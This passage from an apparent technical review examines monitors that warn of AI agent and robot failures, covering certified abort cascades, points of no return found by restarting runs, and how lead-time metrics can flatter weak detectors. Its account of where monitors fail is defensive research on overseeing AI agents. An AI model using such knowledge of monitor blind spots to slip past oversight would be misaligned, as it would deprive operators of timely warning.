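The two-point margin is needed because the best of 46,656 candidates probably scored well partly by luck. In repeated trials with one model on TextCraft, up to 12 of 20 random splits missed the target on new tasks without the margin, compared with at most four with it.

An operator who needs more assurance can certify the chosen cascade by freezing it and testing it once on fresh successful runs, again with a Clopper–Pearson bound. Because the search did not use these runs, the bound holds no matter how many candidates the search tried. It applies to future runs only if they resemble the test runs.

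The table shows the percentage of generated tokens saved, with the best single gate for comparison. These results rely on the margin rather than the certificate. Average survival stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the target.

| Environment and model | Single gate, 90% survival | Cascade, 90% survival | Single gate, 95% survival | Cascade, 95% survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1 | 60.2 | 25.8 | 45.0 |
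| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 34.7 | 10.7 | 17.2 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9 | 47.3 | 14.3 | 26.8 |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2 | 35.9 | 8.0 | 20.6 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8 | 24.7 | 1.1 | 13.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 54.9 | 3.8 | 41.5 |

The cascade gains most where the probes become reliable late, because it can leave the early gates open and use its budget in later rounds. For the smallest model on WebShop, the saving at 95% survival falls from about 42% to 10% with behavioural features alone.

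Ruan and colleagues report only pooled results, so the probes, like the monitors trained on logs, may be detecting hard tasks rather than runs that are going wrong. This matters little for their goal of saving compute, since abandoning a hopeless task does that too.

### How much data a guarantee needs

The certificate has a limit that no improvement in the probes can remove. Suppose all n successful test runs survive the cascade. If the true survival rate is ρ, this happens with probability ρⁿ. At 95% confidence, the test can rule out only those values of ρ for which ρⁿ is below 0.05, so the best possible lower bound is

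ρ = 0.05^(1/n)

With 114 successful runs, the bound is 97.4%. Certifying 98% takes 149 successful runs, and certifying 99% takes 299. These numbers assume that the cascade aborts none of the successful runs. If it aborts one, certifying 98% takes 236.

When there is too little data, Ruan and colleagues' system aborts nothing. They saw this on ALFWorld, a harder environment of simulated household tasks, where the smallest model succeeded in only 106 of 477 runs and the cascade saved between 2 and 4% of tokens. This default is sensible when the aim is to save compute, since a missed failure only wastes tokens. If the agent can delete records or injure someone, the default is wrong, because the monitor raises no alarm when its designers know least about the agent.

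Sadhuka and colleagues note that the same mathematics can limit missed failures instead, using failed runs in place of successful ones. Certifying a 99% detection rate takes 299 failed runs, all of them detected. If 1% of runs fail, that means collecting about 30,000 runs. Even then, the certificate covers only detection at some point in the run. Certifying detection before the point of no return would also require locating that point in each failed run.

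### Setting the threshold by cost

A false-alarm limit of 5 or 10% is a convention and may be far from what an operator can tolerate. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used the frequency of failures, the length of runs and the timing of alarms to calculate that their simple robot monitor would break even at a false-alarm rate of 1.01%. They had tuned it for 5%, and it reached 7.25% on new runs. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would have broken even at only about 3%.

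If a warning costs W and prevents a failure that would cost L, a one-off decision is easy: warn when the probability of failure is above W/L. With a running system there is a third possibility, which is to wait for more evidence and perhaps warn later. Li, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, work out when waiting is the better choice. Their value function gives the lowest expected cost from now on, given the operator's current belief b about the state of the bridge:

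V(b) = min{ W, q · L + γ(1 − q) · E[V(b′)] }

Here W is mainly the cost of closing the bridge, q is the probability that it fails before the next decision, b′ is the belief after the next measurements, and γ discounts later costs. The second expression, the cost of waiting, includes the risk of failure in the meantime but also the chance to decide again with better information.

For example, suppose failure is a loss of 100, closure is a loss of 5, and there is no discounting. There is a 10% chance that the bridge has a crack that will eventually destroy it, and the next measurement will show for certain whether it does. The expected loss from eventual failure is 10, which exceeds the loss from closure, but whether the operator should close the bridge now depends on how likely a cracked bridge is to fail before the measurement. If that chance is 10%, waiting has an expected loss of 1.45,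 made up of 1 from early failure and 0.45 from the 9% chance of finding the crack in time and closing the bridge. This is much less than 5, so the operator should wait. If the chance is 60%, waiting has an expected loss of 6.2, and the operator should close the bridge immediately. The probability of eventual failure is 10% in both cases, so a score that estimates only that probability cannot distinguish them. A software agent about to place an order that nobody can delete resembles the second case.

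Real bridges are too complicated for an exact solution, so Li, Beck and colleagues simulate many possible futures from the current belief and pick the threshold on predicted risk that gives the lowest average cost. They repeat this whenever new data arrive. The threshold falls as the cost of a collapse rises relative to that of disrupting traffic, so warnings come earlier.

The method was applied to recorded data from two bridges. On a Swedish railway bridge with a partly cracked member, the best threshold for the two sensors nearest the damage was a predicted failure probability of about 0.06%. The method didn't recommend immediate closure even after the crack had appeared, because the risk over the following weeks was still small. On a cable-stayed bridge in China, the method issued a warning for one cable in month 53, and inspectors found broken wires in that cable in the sixth year. The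 method gave no warning for the undamaged cable next to it. Two cables are too few to estimate a detection or false-alarm rate.

On the Swedish bridge, the researchers also compared their method, which updates the threshold, with a fixed threshold. The expected cost was €1.287 million with the updated threshold and €3.31 million with the fixed one. The updated threshold produced a warning at month 24, while the fixed one would have produced none before month 50. However, the researchers replaced the forecasts with the next five sets of actual measurements, which an operator would not have had at the time. The saving therefore depends on knowing those measurements in advance, and on the assumed costs of closures, rebuilding and lost lives.

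## Locating the point of no return by restarting runs

Logs don't show when a run became unrecoverable, but researchers can find out in a simulator, where they can return to any moment of the run and try again.

Researchers save the complete state at several steps of a failed run, restart the agent from each saved state many times with randomness on, and count the successes. If k of n restarts from state s succeed, the estimated recoverability of s is k/n. The point of no return is the first tested step at which this estimate is near zero and stays there at every later tested step. Suppose four restarts from each of steps 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 give 3, 2, 0, 1 and 0 successes. The point of no return is then step 250 rather than step 150, because one restart from step 200 succeeded.

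The method works only if the agent or the simulator behaves with some randomness. If the simulator always responded in the same way and the agent always took its most likely action, every restart would repeat the recorded failure, and the run would seem lost from its first step. The method also requires the whole failed run, including what came after each probe, so it can be used to check alarms afterwards but not to raise them during the run.

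### OpenVLA on ten manipulation tasks

Rogers and colleagues applied this method to OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters, on ten simulated tasks from the LIBERO-10 benchmark. They ran each task from 50 starting positions, for a total of 500 runs, and the model always took its most likely action. A run counted as a failure if the model had not completed the task within 520 steps. The model succeeded in 51.6% of runs overall. Its success rate by task ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for putting a book in a desk caddy.

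They held out 95 runs for testing, 51 of which failed. They probed the failed runs at 838 points, about 16 per run, and restarted the policy four times from each point, now sampling its actions at random. OpenVLA acts only on the current camera image and the instruction, so a restart needed only the saved simulator state. With four restarts, the estimated chance of success can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so under their cut-off of 0.1 a state counted as lost only when all four restarts failed.

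The risk estimate was a probability of failure computed from OpenVLA's hidden activations. A network called a sparse autoencoder converted the activations into 2,048 features, with at most 64 active at once. A logistic regression then computed the probability from the average of these features over the last 40 steps.

To test this score while failed runs could still recover, Rogers and colleagues cut each one off at its last recoverable probe. They compared it with successful runs at the same times, so that the score couldn't do well just by tracking elapsed time. The AUROC was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79). The same predictor using raw activations reached 0.65, but the intervals overlap too much to show that the sparse features are better.

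This comparison includes only 25 of the 51 failures. It excludes runs that already looked unrecoverable at the first probe, since they may have become so at any earlier time. It also excludes runs whose point of no return came after step 420, because restarts that late may fail simply because little time remains.

The alarm sounded when the score reached the threshold at two evaluations in a row. The table gives the results at three thresholds, with lead time measured from the alarm to the point of no return.

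| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Failures with an alarm before the point of no return | Median lead of those alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

The middle threshold looks the most useful. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removes more than half of the false alarms and shortens the median lead by only 30 steps, although it also loses a third of the timely detections. At OpenVLA's overall failure rate, the lowest threshold gives about 1.3 timely alarms for every false one, and the middle threshold gives about 2.1. The highest threshold gives only 2.2 and misses two thirds of the failures.

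These rates come from few runs. The 14% is six of 44 successful runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 27%. The leads are also uncertain because Rogers and colleagues placed their probes within 40 steps of the predictor's alarm or of a sudden rise in its score, leaving gaps between probes. The estimated point of no return always falls on a probe, but the run may have become unrecoverable at any time since the last probe with a successful restart. The reported lead can therefore be too long by up to the width of a gap.

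The restarts also helped show which changes in the predicted-failure score give useful warning. Of the short, sudden spikes in the score, 83% came when estimated recoverability had already fallen to 0.1 or below. During the spikes that came before then, recoverability dropped no more than in comparable intervals without a spike, though four restarts per probe may be too few to detect a small difference. On these tasks, an alarm triggered by a sudden jump would usually come too late, while the gradual rise in the score gave more warning.

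### How many restarts are enough?

A state with a 25% chance of recovery fails all four restarts with probability 0.75⁴, or 32%. About a third of such states would therefore look lost. More generally, if all n restarts fail, the highest recoverability that the test cannot rule out at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Restarts, all unsuccessful | Highest recoverability not ruled out |
|---|---|
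| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |

Ruling out a chance of success above 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 restarts that all fail, since 0.9²⁹ is 0.047 and 0.9²⁸ is 0.052. A single OpenVLA probe with no successes is therefore weak evidence that the arm could no longer recover.

Requiring every later estimate to be near zero corrects some of these errors, because one later success shows that the run was not yet lost. With four restarts per probe, two neighbouring probes that each have a 25% chance of recovery will both look lost only 10% of the time. But the rule can also place the point of no return too late. Suppose recoverability has dropped to 2%, which most people would call near zero, and ten more probes follow. There is a 55% chance that at least one of their 40 restarts succeeds. One success in four gives an estimate of 0.25, so the run counts as recoverable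 up to that probe. Adding more probes makes this error more likely, and the remedy is to run more restarts at each one.

Even unlimited restarts would leave two biases in the OpenVLA results. The first comes from the step limit. A run with too little time left is lost if the deadline is real, but if the limit is only a benchmark convention, the robot might succeed with another minute.

The second bias comes from switching to random actions, which changes the policy. Random actions can free a robot that would otherwise stay stuck, as with the arm jammed in the microwave, and so raise the estimate. When the robot is moving fast or carrying something, they make it drop objects more often, which lowers the estimate. Because the direction of the bias depends on the stage of the task, no single correction would remove it.

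### Coding agents restarted from snapshots

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used far more restarts per run. Its agent fixed bugs from real software projects, and a fix counted as a success if it passed the project's own tests. The agent attempted each of 150 tasks eight times, with up to 100 steps per attempt. It solved 77 tasks every time and 28 tasks never. The researchers took failed runs only from the 21 tasks it had solved two to six times, because the other tasks were unlikely to produce promising runs that later failed.

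To recreate an intermediate state, they started a fresh copy of the software environment, repeated the recorded commands and checked each output and the changed files against the record. They then saved snapshots every five steps up to step 50 and every ten after that. The search for the point of no return went as follows:

1. Restart the agent eight times from each snapshot.
2. Where the success rate falls by at least 0.25 between two snapshots, test the steps in between to narrow down the drop.
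3. Raise the number of restarts to 32 on both sides of the largest drop.
4. At the first snapshot with no successes, raise the number to 24, and accept the state as lost only if the upper confidence limit on recoverability is below 15%.
5. Work backwards to find the earliest step that passes the same test.

With no successes in 24 restarts, the approximate formula gives an upper limit of 10% on the success rate, and the exact upper limit is 12%. Both are low enough to pass the test, but one success in 24 restarts is enough to fail it.

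This took an average of 331 restarts per failed run, 55 of which were for a separate comparison with judges. All 47 runs ended up with a point of no return that passed the test. The largest single drop in the chance of success came a median of 28% of the way through the run, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later. In 17 runs, one drop accounted for at least half of the decline, while in the other 30 the chance of success fell gradually over several steps.

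In one of the sudden cases, the agent was investigating a spacing bug in the plotting library matplotlib. Nine of 32 restarts succeeded from step 5, after the agent had read the right part of the code. At step 6, it decided that the fault must be in a different class and searched for that class, and none of the 32 restarts from there succeeded. The search changed nothing on the machine, but the restarts kept the agent's written reasoning, which now included the wrong diagnosis, and the agent didn't abandon it.

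The largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit in 35 of the 47 runs. A monitor that waits for a bad edit or a failing test will therefore often miss the best time to intervene, when every file is still intact and a person could correct the agent in one sentence.

Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to read the failed runs and mark the first mistake. Only seven of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop in the chance of success, but this is a harsh test because the restart method itself found the exact step in only 28% of simulated repeats. In a fairer test, they checked 95 of the marked steps for any fall in the chance of success and found none at 64 of them, although 16 restarts on each side of a step could miss a small fall. The models marked 162 mistakes, 43 of them after the point of no return. AgentForesight's labels for naturally occurring failures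 also relied on the judgment of language models, so a monitor trained on those labels may learn to recognise steps that look wrong rather than steps that cause the failure.

The shrinking step budget also affected these results, as 31% of restarts ran out of steps. When the researchers repeated the first pass on ten runs and gave every restart the full 100 steps, the largest drop moved later in four runs and earlier in none. With a weaker agent that often ran out of time, the largest drop moved later in all ten.

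In two of the 47 runs, the point of no return was at step 0. The agent had solved each task in two of its eight original attempts, but that seems to have been luck, because eight fresh attempts at each all failed. No alarm can come before step 0, so the sensible precaution would have been not to give the agent those tasks.

### Resampling failed reasoning

Restarts are easiest when a language model interacts with nothing outside its own text, because the text so far is then the whole state. Restarting a run only requires copying that text and letting the model continue. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) used this to look for forking tokens, which are single words or parts of words whose replacement leads to a very different outcome. It resampled the rest of the text from each position and looked for abrupt changes in the distribution of answers.

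Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling*, did this on a larger scale with 636 failed runs. They sampled eight continuations from each of 6,346 positions and called a position recoverable if at least one reached the correct answer. Average recoverability fell as positions got later in the run (rank correlation −0.79). In their fitted model, the odds that a position is recoverable fall about thirteenfold from the start of a failed run to its end.

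Depth alone separated recoverable from unrecoverable positions with an AUROC of 0.68, so a risk estimate meant to track recoverability has to beat that figure. Depth is still a crude guide to any single position. The labels are crude too, because all eight continuations from a position with a 10% chance of recovery will fail 43% of the time. Guo and colleagues needed only a rough guide to decide where in failed runs to make extra attempts during training.

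In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restarted a small reasoning model (1.5 billion parameters) from just before its mistakes on competition mathematics problems. A stronger language model, with human checks, judged each paragraph of its reasoning valid or invalid. More than 85% of the changes from valid to invalid came in the first 30% of the run, and the model typically wrote many more paragraphs that followed sensibly from the mistake.

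When Zhu and colleagues sampled new continuations from the last valid paragraph, more than 20% of the failed runs produced at least one correct answer, so the model was capable of solving those problems. Most failed runs produced no correct answer, even when restarted from before the supposed mistake. Some of those problems may have been too hard for such a small model. In other cases, the run may have gone wrong before the paragraph that the judge marked, as often happened with the coding agent. The share of runs rescued also depends on how many continuations the researchers sample, since one correct answer is enough to count a run as rescued.

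The early part of a failed run can still be worth keeping. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. When it failed a task, they gave it up to five new tries from different steps of the failed run. Tries from just before the step where a language model had placed the error succeeded more often than fresh starts, and so did tries from a randomly chosen earlier step. The advantage shrank as the number of tries grew.

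### Recoverable by whom?

All these estimates apply to the agent that made the mistake, so an overseer who can hand control to someone more capable has more time to intervene. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm in *FailPoint-X*. They restored 240 states from around the onset of the policy's own failures and restarted the policy three times from each. It succeeded in 22% of restarts. A human operator who took over from restored states in similar failures succeeded in 89% of attempts. The operator had more time per attempt, but giving the policy the same time raised its success rate only to 23%.

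They then trained the policy on recordings of the operator's recoveries. When they restarted it from the same 240 states, its success rate rose to 52%. The original policy had failed all three restarts from 154 of those states, which would count as lost under a rule like the one for OpenVLA. The retrained policy succeeded in 47% of restarts from these 154 states, compared with 3.7% for a control policy given the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations, so luck in the original restarts explains little of the improvement. A point of no return measured for one version of a policy can therefore be very inaccurate for the next.

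An overseer might also hand the run over to another program, and *SimPT* (2026) comes close to measuring how late a handover can still succeed. After a failed run, it gives saved states to a scripted expert, starting from the most advanced stage of the task and moving back until the expert succeeds. This roughly locates the last stage at which the expert could have rescued the run, although a single attempt from each state gives only a weak estimate of the expert's chance of success.

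How to handle randomness also depends on whether the restarts are meant to compare responses or to estimate one response's chance of success. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) draws the random disturbances once and applies the same ones to every alternative it tries from a given state, so that no alternative does better just because it faced easier disturbances. Estimating recoverability requires fresh disturbances for each restart, because otherwise the results cover only one set of possible conditions.

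### When the world cannot be restored

Restoring an earlier state can be difficult even in a simulator. In the robot simulator used for *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), a restored state drifts by up to a centimetre, because the saved observations leave out hidden quantities such as velocities and the controller's current target. That can be enough to change whether a gripper closes on a handle. *CALVIN-MAX* therefore repeats all the recorded actions from the beginning in a fresh copy of the simulator. In a check of 293 replays, 283 matched the original exactly. The policy's memory and queued actions also have to be saved, except with models like OpenVLA, which have neither.

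Replay works only if the environment responds the same way each time. Shen and colleagues could reproduce 70 of 94 coding runs, and most of the others contained commands that print random values. They dropped the runs they could not reproduce, because a restart from a slightly different state would not test the original run.

Restarting runs is even harder with software in real use. Bang and colleagues point out that nobody can reset a production website to an earlier moment, and that a browser's back button doesn't help with a desktop program. An overseer also can't check a restored state by looking at it, since a settings file may have changed while the screen looks the same. Bang and colleagues instead carry out the remaining actions of a run known to succeed and check whether they still produce the right result. This works well in a sandbox, but on a live system the test itself could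 send an email or place an order.

With a physical robot, researchers can return the arm to an earlier position but not necessarily the objects around it. When *Rewind-IL* (2026) detects a failure, it drives the joints straight back to a recorded checkpoint and clears the planned actions. If the robot has knocked over a cup, the cup stays where it fell. The next attempt may well succeed, but its outcome doesn't measure how recoverable the original state was. For short movements that someone can set up again by hand, researchers can measure this directly by repeating the whole movement and intervening at different times, as in PREFAIL's emergency-stop tests.

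When a run cannot be restarted at all, researchers have to rely on weaker evidence, such as a person's judgment (as in PAINT), restarts simulated with a learned world model, or comparisons between patients' records.

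## Measuring lead time over many stochastic runs

Once researchers know when a run passed the point of no return, they can subtract the time of the alarm to get the alarm's lead time. One lead time is weak evidence about a detector, because chance affects how quickly a run goes wrong. In the seven-state corridor, an alarm based on a perfect risk estimate comes one step before the point of no return in 68% of failing runs and at least three steps before it in the rest, even though all the runs have the same policy, alarm rule and starting state. Lead time is therefore a distribution, and estimating it takes many runs under the same conditions.

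A curve describes this distribution best. For each delay d, count the failed runs in which the alarm came more than d before the chosen event, and divide by the number of all failed runs, including those with no alarm:

S(d) = failed runs with a lead above d / all failed runs

S(0) is the share of failures with any warning before the event. If the event is the point of no return and the overseer needs d steps to respond, S(d) is the share of failures with an actionable alarm. In the corridor, S(0) is 100% and S(2) is 32%. The median lead over all failures is the delay at which S(d) drops to one half. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the leads, measures how much leads vary between runs.

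### Missed failures and always-on alarms

Many studies calculate the median lead time over detected failures only, which favours a detector that misses the failures that are hard to detect early. Suppose 40 runs fail slowly and 60 fail abruptly. Detector A catches only the slow failures, 40 steps ahead. Detector B catches the slow failures 40 steps ahead and the abrupt ones 8 steps ahead. The median is 40 steps for A and 8 for B, so A scores better even though B also catches the 60 failures that A misses.

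| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 40% | 100% |
| Median lead, detected failures only | 40 steps | 8 steps |
| Median lead, all failures, misses as zero | 0 steps | 8 steps |
| Failures with a lead above 5 steps | 40% | 100% |

B is at least as good as A in every run, but its median lead time over detected failures is a fifth of A's. Counting each miss as a lead time of zero correctly ranks B above A.

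That correction doesn't help with an alarm that sounds at the first step of every run, which detects every failure with the longest possible lead. A random alarm does almost as well. Suppose failed runs last 200 steps, successful runs last 100, and an alarm sounds with a probability of 2% at each step, whatever the agent is doing. It sounds in 98% of failed runs, with a median lead of about 165 steps, and in 87% of successful runs. The gap between 98% and 87% arises only because failed runs last longer, so it isn't evidence of skill.

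Researchers who predict road accidents from dashcam videos have dealt with this problem for years. *Agent-Centric Risk Assessment* (2017) showed that lowering the alarm threshold catches more accidents and lengthens the lead time. It averaged the lead time over all thresholds, including those so low that no driver would tolerate the false alarms. *Uncertainty-based Traffic Accident Anticipation with Spatio-Temporal Relational Learning* (2020) argued that a long lead time is meaningless unless the predictions are accurate.

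Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction*, calculate lead time only at thresholds that keep the false-alarm rate under a cap, and they count a missed accident as zero. On the larger of their two video collections, the mean lead was 1.59 seconds without a cap, 0.86 seconds with a 10% cap and 0.44 seconds with a 1% cap, so much of the uncapped lead depended on thresholds with many false alarms. The caps reduced detection more in clips taken earlier. Average detection fell from 72% without a cap to 21% with the 10% cap and 2% with the 1% cap for clips taken 1.5 to 2 seconds before the accident, and from 94% to 67% and 34% for clips taken 0.5 to 1 second before.

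The robot monitor *ReAP* provides a similar comparison for two robot policies, OpenVLA and π0, on ten simulated tasks. A vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, estimated when each failure began from camera images 25 steps apart, then refined the estimate using images three steps apart around it. The table gives the mean lead from the alarm to the estimated onset for detected failures only. A negative lead means the alarms came after the onset on average. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the paper's detection counts and balanced accuracies, where balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm.

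| Policy | Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Mean lead, share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | SAFE-LSTM | 16% | 11% | +10.0% |
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 81% | 27% | +8.1% |
| OpenVLA | FIPER | 68% | 7% | −48.7% |
| π0 | Diff-DAgger | 99% | 93% | +12.0% |
| π0 | ReAP | 78% | 5% | +4.5% |
| π0 | SAFE-MLP | 84% | 11% | −1.9% |

SAFE-LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the policy's internal features, has the longest lead time on OpenVLA, but that figure is based on only about 12 of 75 failures. Diff-DAgger, which measures the policy's uncertainty about its own actions, has the longest lead time on π0, but it raises an alarm in almost every run. ReAP's lead times are shorter but more credible, at about 43 frames on OpenVLA and 24 on π0 in failed runs of 535 frames.

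Even these figures don't show the spread between runs. The paper reports variation only between three training seeds, so a reader can't tell how many of ReAP's alarms came after the onset. The onset times are also one model's estimates, which the paper calls approximate.

ReAP's main score avoids both problems of the median over detected failures. It averages the share of successful runs without an alarm and the mean share of the run remaining at the alarm across all failed runs, with misses counted as zero. An alarm that always sounds at the first step scores 0.5, as does one that never sounds. On π0, Diff-DAgger scores 0.454 and ReAP scores 0.780. However, the score measures the time from the alarm to the end of the run, which may have little to do with when the failure happened.

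### Which event, and in which unit

Many failed runs end only because they reach the step limit, so lead time measured to the end of the run depends on that limit. Suppose a robot jams and the alarm sounds at step 300. The lead time is 220 steps (42% of the run) if the limit is 520 steps, and 700 steps (70%) if the limit is 1,000, even though the detector is no better.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, use a program to date each failure by the first dropped object, wrong object or stall in progress, or by the time limit if the program finds none of these. They warn that a timeout may come well after recovery became impossible, and say that someone should check the recorded failure times before relying on a lead time.

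Measuring lead time to an annotated onset avoids using the time limit, but the onset can come before or after the point of no return. In one failure from *FailPoint-X*, a robot put a book in the wrong place, and the failure is annotated at steps 266 to 297. Li and colleagues restarted the run from step 281. The original policy failed all three times, but two retrained versions succeeded all three times. They chose this case for its clear contrast, so it isn't typical. It still shows that a better policy can rescue a run after the annotated onset. With the open bag of sweets, the point of no return came first, because a spill was already inevitable while the camera image still looked normal.

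Researchers also disagree about how to count alarms that come before the onset. Zhao and colleagues count them as false, because the danger that triggered the alarm is usually unrelated to the later accident. They attribute earlier reports of lead times above three seconds to such alarms. *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (2026) likewise proposes that the risk score stay low until there are visible signs of danger. ReAP counts these alarms as early warnings, which is reasonable if a robot's planned action already indicates a problem.

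Comparing failing runs with successful ones can help show whether early alarms are informative. If the alarm has sounded by step 100 in 25% of failing runs and 20% of successful ones, only about five of those 25 percentage points can reflect the coming failure. Even those five may arise because the alarm sounds more often on hard tasks, so the comparison should use runs of the same task where possible.

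Rogers and colleagues measured lead time to the point of no return, but their medians include only alarms that came before that point. At their strictest threshold, only a third of failures had a timely alarm, so the median over all failures would be zero if the rest were counted as having no lead time.

Steps are the natural unit for comparing lead time with the warning horizon used in training, but an overseer needs to know the lead time in seconds. Reporting it as a share of the run, as PrefixGuard does, makes runs of different lengths comparable but doesn't show how many steps or seconds remain.

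*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured lead time in seconds for 13 general-purpose AI models that accept video. The test set has 481 videos of accidents and 259 of safe scenes, from driving, healthcare, homes and industry. Annotators marked the first frame that justified a warning and the first frame of the accident, and the median interval between them was 3.0 seconds. A first warning was valid if it fell within that interval. Valid first warnings came a median of 1.7 seconds before the accident, and 35.1% came less than one second before.

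These figures exclude missed accidents and accidents for which the first warning came too early. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had median leads above three seconds, and both were among the models that warned most readily. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a warning in 46.7% of the safe videos and averaged 38.9 warnings per ordinary driving clip. The researchers think its early valid warnings were probably due to luck.

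The benchmark also reports how many warnings remain valid when the overseer needs a minimum time, which gives a few points on the curve S(d). For driving videos, the models' first warning was valid in an average of 24.7% of accidents with no minimum, 17.0% with a minimum of half a second and 10.1% with a minimum of one second. Even these percentages are calculated as if the model answered instantly. In May 2026, the fastest model took a median of 3.5 seconds to process each three-second window, which is longer than the typical interval between the first sign of danger and the accident.

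### How many failed runs are enough

The interquartile range describes how much lead times vary between runs, and more runs will not make it narrower. The confidence interval describes the uncertainty in the estimated median, which shrinks as more failures are recorded.

A 95% confidence interval for the median lead time, with observed leads as its endpoints, requires at least six failures. Each lead has an even chance of falling above or below the true median, so the range from the shortest lead to the longest misses the median with probability 2 × 0.5ⁿ for n failures. This probability is 12.5% with four failures, above the 5% limit, and 3.1% with six. With 36 failures, the interval runs from the 12th shortest lead to the 25th. If only 2% of runs fail, collecting 36 failures takes about 1,800 runs.

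Counting steps instead of runs makes a test look much larger than it is, because neighbouring steps in a run are similar. Mahato and Ren recommend resampling whole runs. For the median lead, this means drawing as many failed runs as the original sample had, at random and allowing repeats, and recalculating the median. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the medians forms the confidence interval. If the result is meant to hold for new tasks or new patients, the resampling has to draw whole tasks or patients.

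Rates per step can also mislead because they don't show how many separate warnings an overseer would receive. Mahato and Ren trained a monitor that recognised the steps just before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972. When the robot's camera images were unaltered, warnings were active during only 2.6% of steps, but these steps came in short bursts, so an overseer would have received 3.32 separate warnings per run.

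### The catheter study

*Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests an alarm on 1,000 simulated runs and 20 physical ones. The robot steers a guidewire and a catheter through the veins of the head. Surgeons can use this route to place brain-recording electrodes without opening the skull. In Task A, the robot goes from the jugular vein in the neck to the lower end of the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein along the midline of the brain. Task B continues to the top of that vein.

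The policy learned in simulation on many distorted copies of one vein model. The researchers then tested it on that model and on a second, unfamiliar one, with 250 runs for each combination of task and model. The policy added no randomness to its actions in these tests, but the runs differed because each had a randomly chosen start and target. The results therefore cover variation between starts and targets within two sets of veins, but not variation between patients.

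The researchers trained a separate recurrent network for each task on the horizon label with H = 20, so each network estimates the probability of failure within the next 20 steps. At each step, the network receives the positions of the guidewire and the target, the last action, the changes since the previous step, and the normalised episode progress. A warning appears as soon as the estimate reaches 0.5.

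| Veins and task | Failed runs | Detection rate (95% interval) | Median lead in steps (interquartile range) | False-alarm rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, A | 36 | 100% (90.4–100%) | 23 (21.8–24) | 2.3% (1.0–5.4%) |
| Familiar, B | 4 | 100% (51.0–100%) | 22 (21.5–22.5) | 0.8% (0.2–2.9%) |
| Unfamiliar, A | 145 | 99.3% (96.2–99.9%) | 27 (26–28) | 6.7% (3.3–13.1%) |
| Unfamiliar, B | 21 | 100% (84.5–100%) | 22 (20–29) | 0.9% (0.2–3.1%) |

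The simulation runs at 7.5 steps per second, so the median lead times are 2.9 to 3.6 seconds. The predictors caught 205 of 206 failures and raised a false alarm in 16 of 794 successful runs. This is excellent detection by the usual measures, and the study reports detection, false alarms, spread and most of the relevant confidence intervals together. But some conditions provide much more evidence than others. Task A in the unfamiliar veins accounts for 70% of the failures, while Task B in the familiar veins had only four. Because failures were so rare in the latter condition, two of its six alarms were false even though the false-alarm rate was 0.8%.

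### What the three seconds measure

A predictor that learned its labels perfectly would raise the alarm 20 steps before every failure. The median leads are 22 to 27 steps, and in three of the four combinations the middle half of the leads spans only one to two steps. Physical trouble, such as a wire catching in a side branch, would be unlikely to begin at almost the same distance from the end of so many runs, so the lead seems to reflect mainly the researchers' choice of a 20-step label.

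The few extra steps may come from the training loss, which gives the two labels different weights because positive steps are rare. If a positive step counted four times as much as a negative one, the ideal score would reach 0.5 when the true probability of failure was 20%. Robertshaw and colleagues don't give the weights, and they tested only one warning horizon. A longer horizon might have given a longer lead time, perhaps with more misses or false alarms.

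Robertshaw and colleagues say that a run failed when it met a task-specific criterion, but they don't define the criterion. Timeouts probably account for many failures. The researchers allowed 450 steps, or about 60 seconds, so that slow but recoverable runs would not count as failures, which implies that runs that reached the limit did count. The simulator comes from *Learning-Based Autonomous Navigation, Benchmark Environments and Simulation Framework for Endovascular Interventions* (Karstensen, Robertshaw and colleagues, 2024). In that paper's tests, a run failed if time ran out, the tip reached the end of a wrong branch, or the simulation broke down.

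If most of the failures were timeouts, a simple timer could have done nearly as well as the predictor. Successful runs took 10 to 13 seconds on average, with standard deviations of about 5 to 6 seconds, so very few would still have been running at step 430, about 57 seconds in. An alarm set for that step would catch every timeout 20 steps ahead and cause hardly any false alarms. The predictor could probably track elapsed time too, since "normalised episode progress" most naturally means the share of the time limit used so far, and a recurrent network can learn to count steps even without it. The average risk estimate stayed low through the early and middle parts of failed runs and rose sharply near the end, as an estimate based on elapsed time would.

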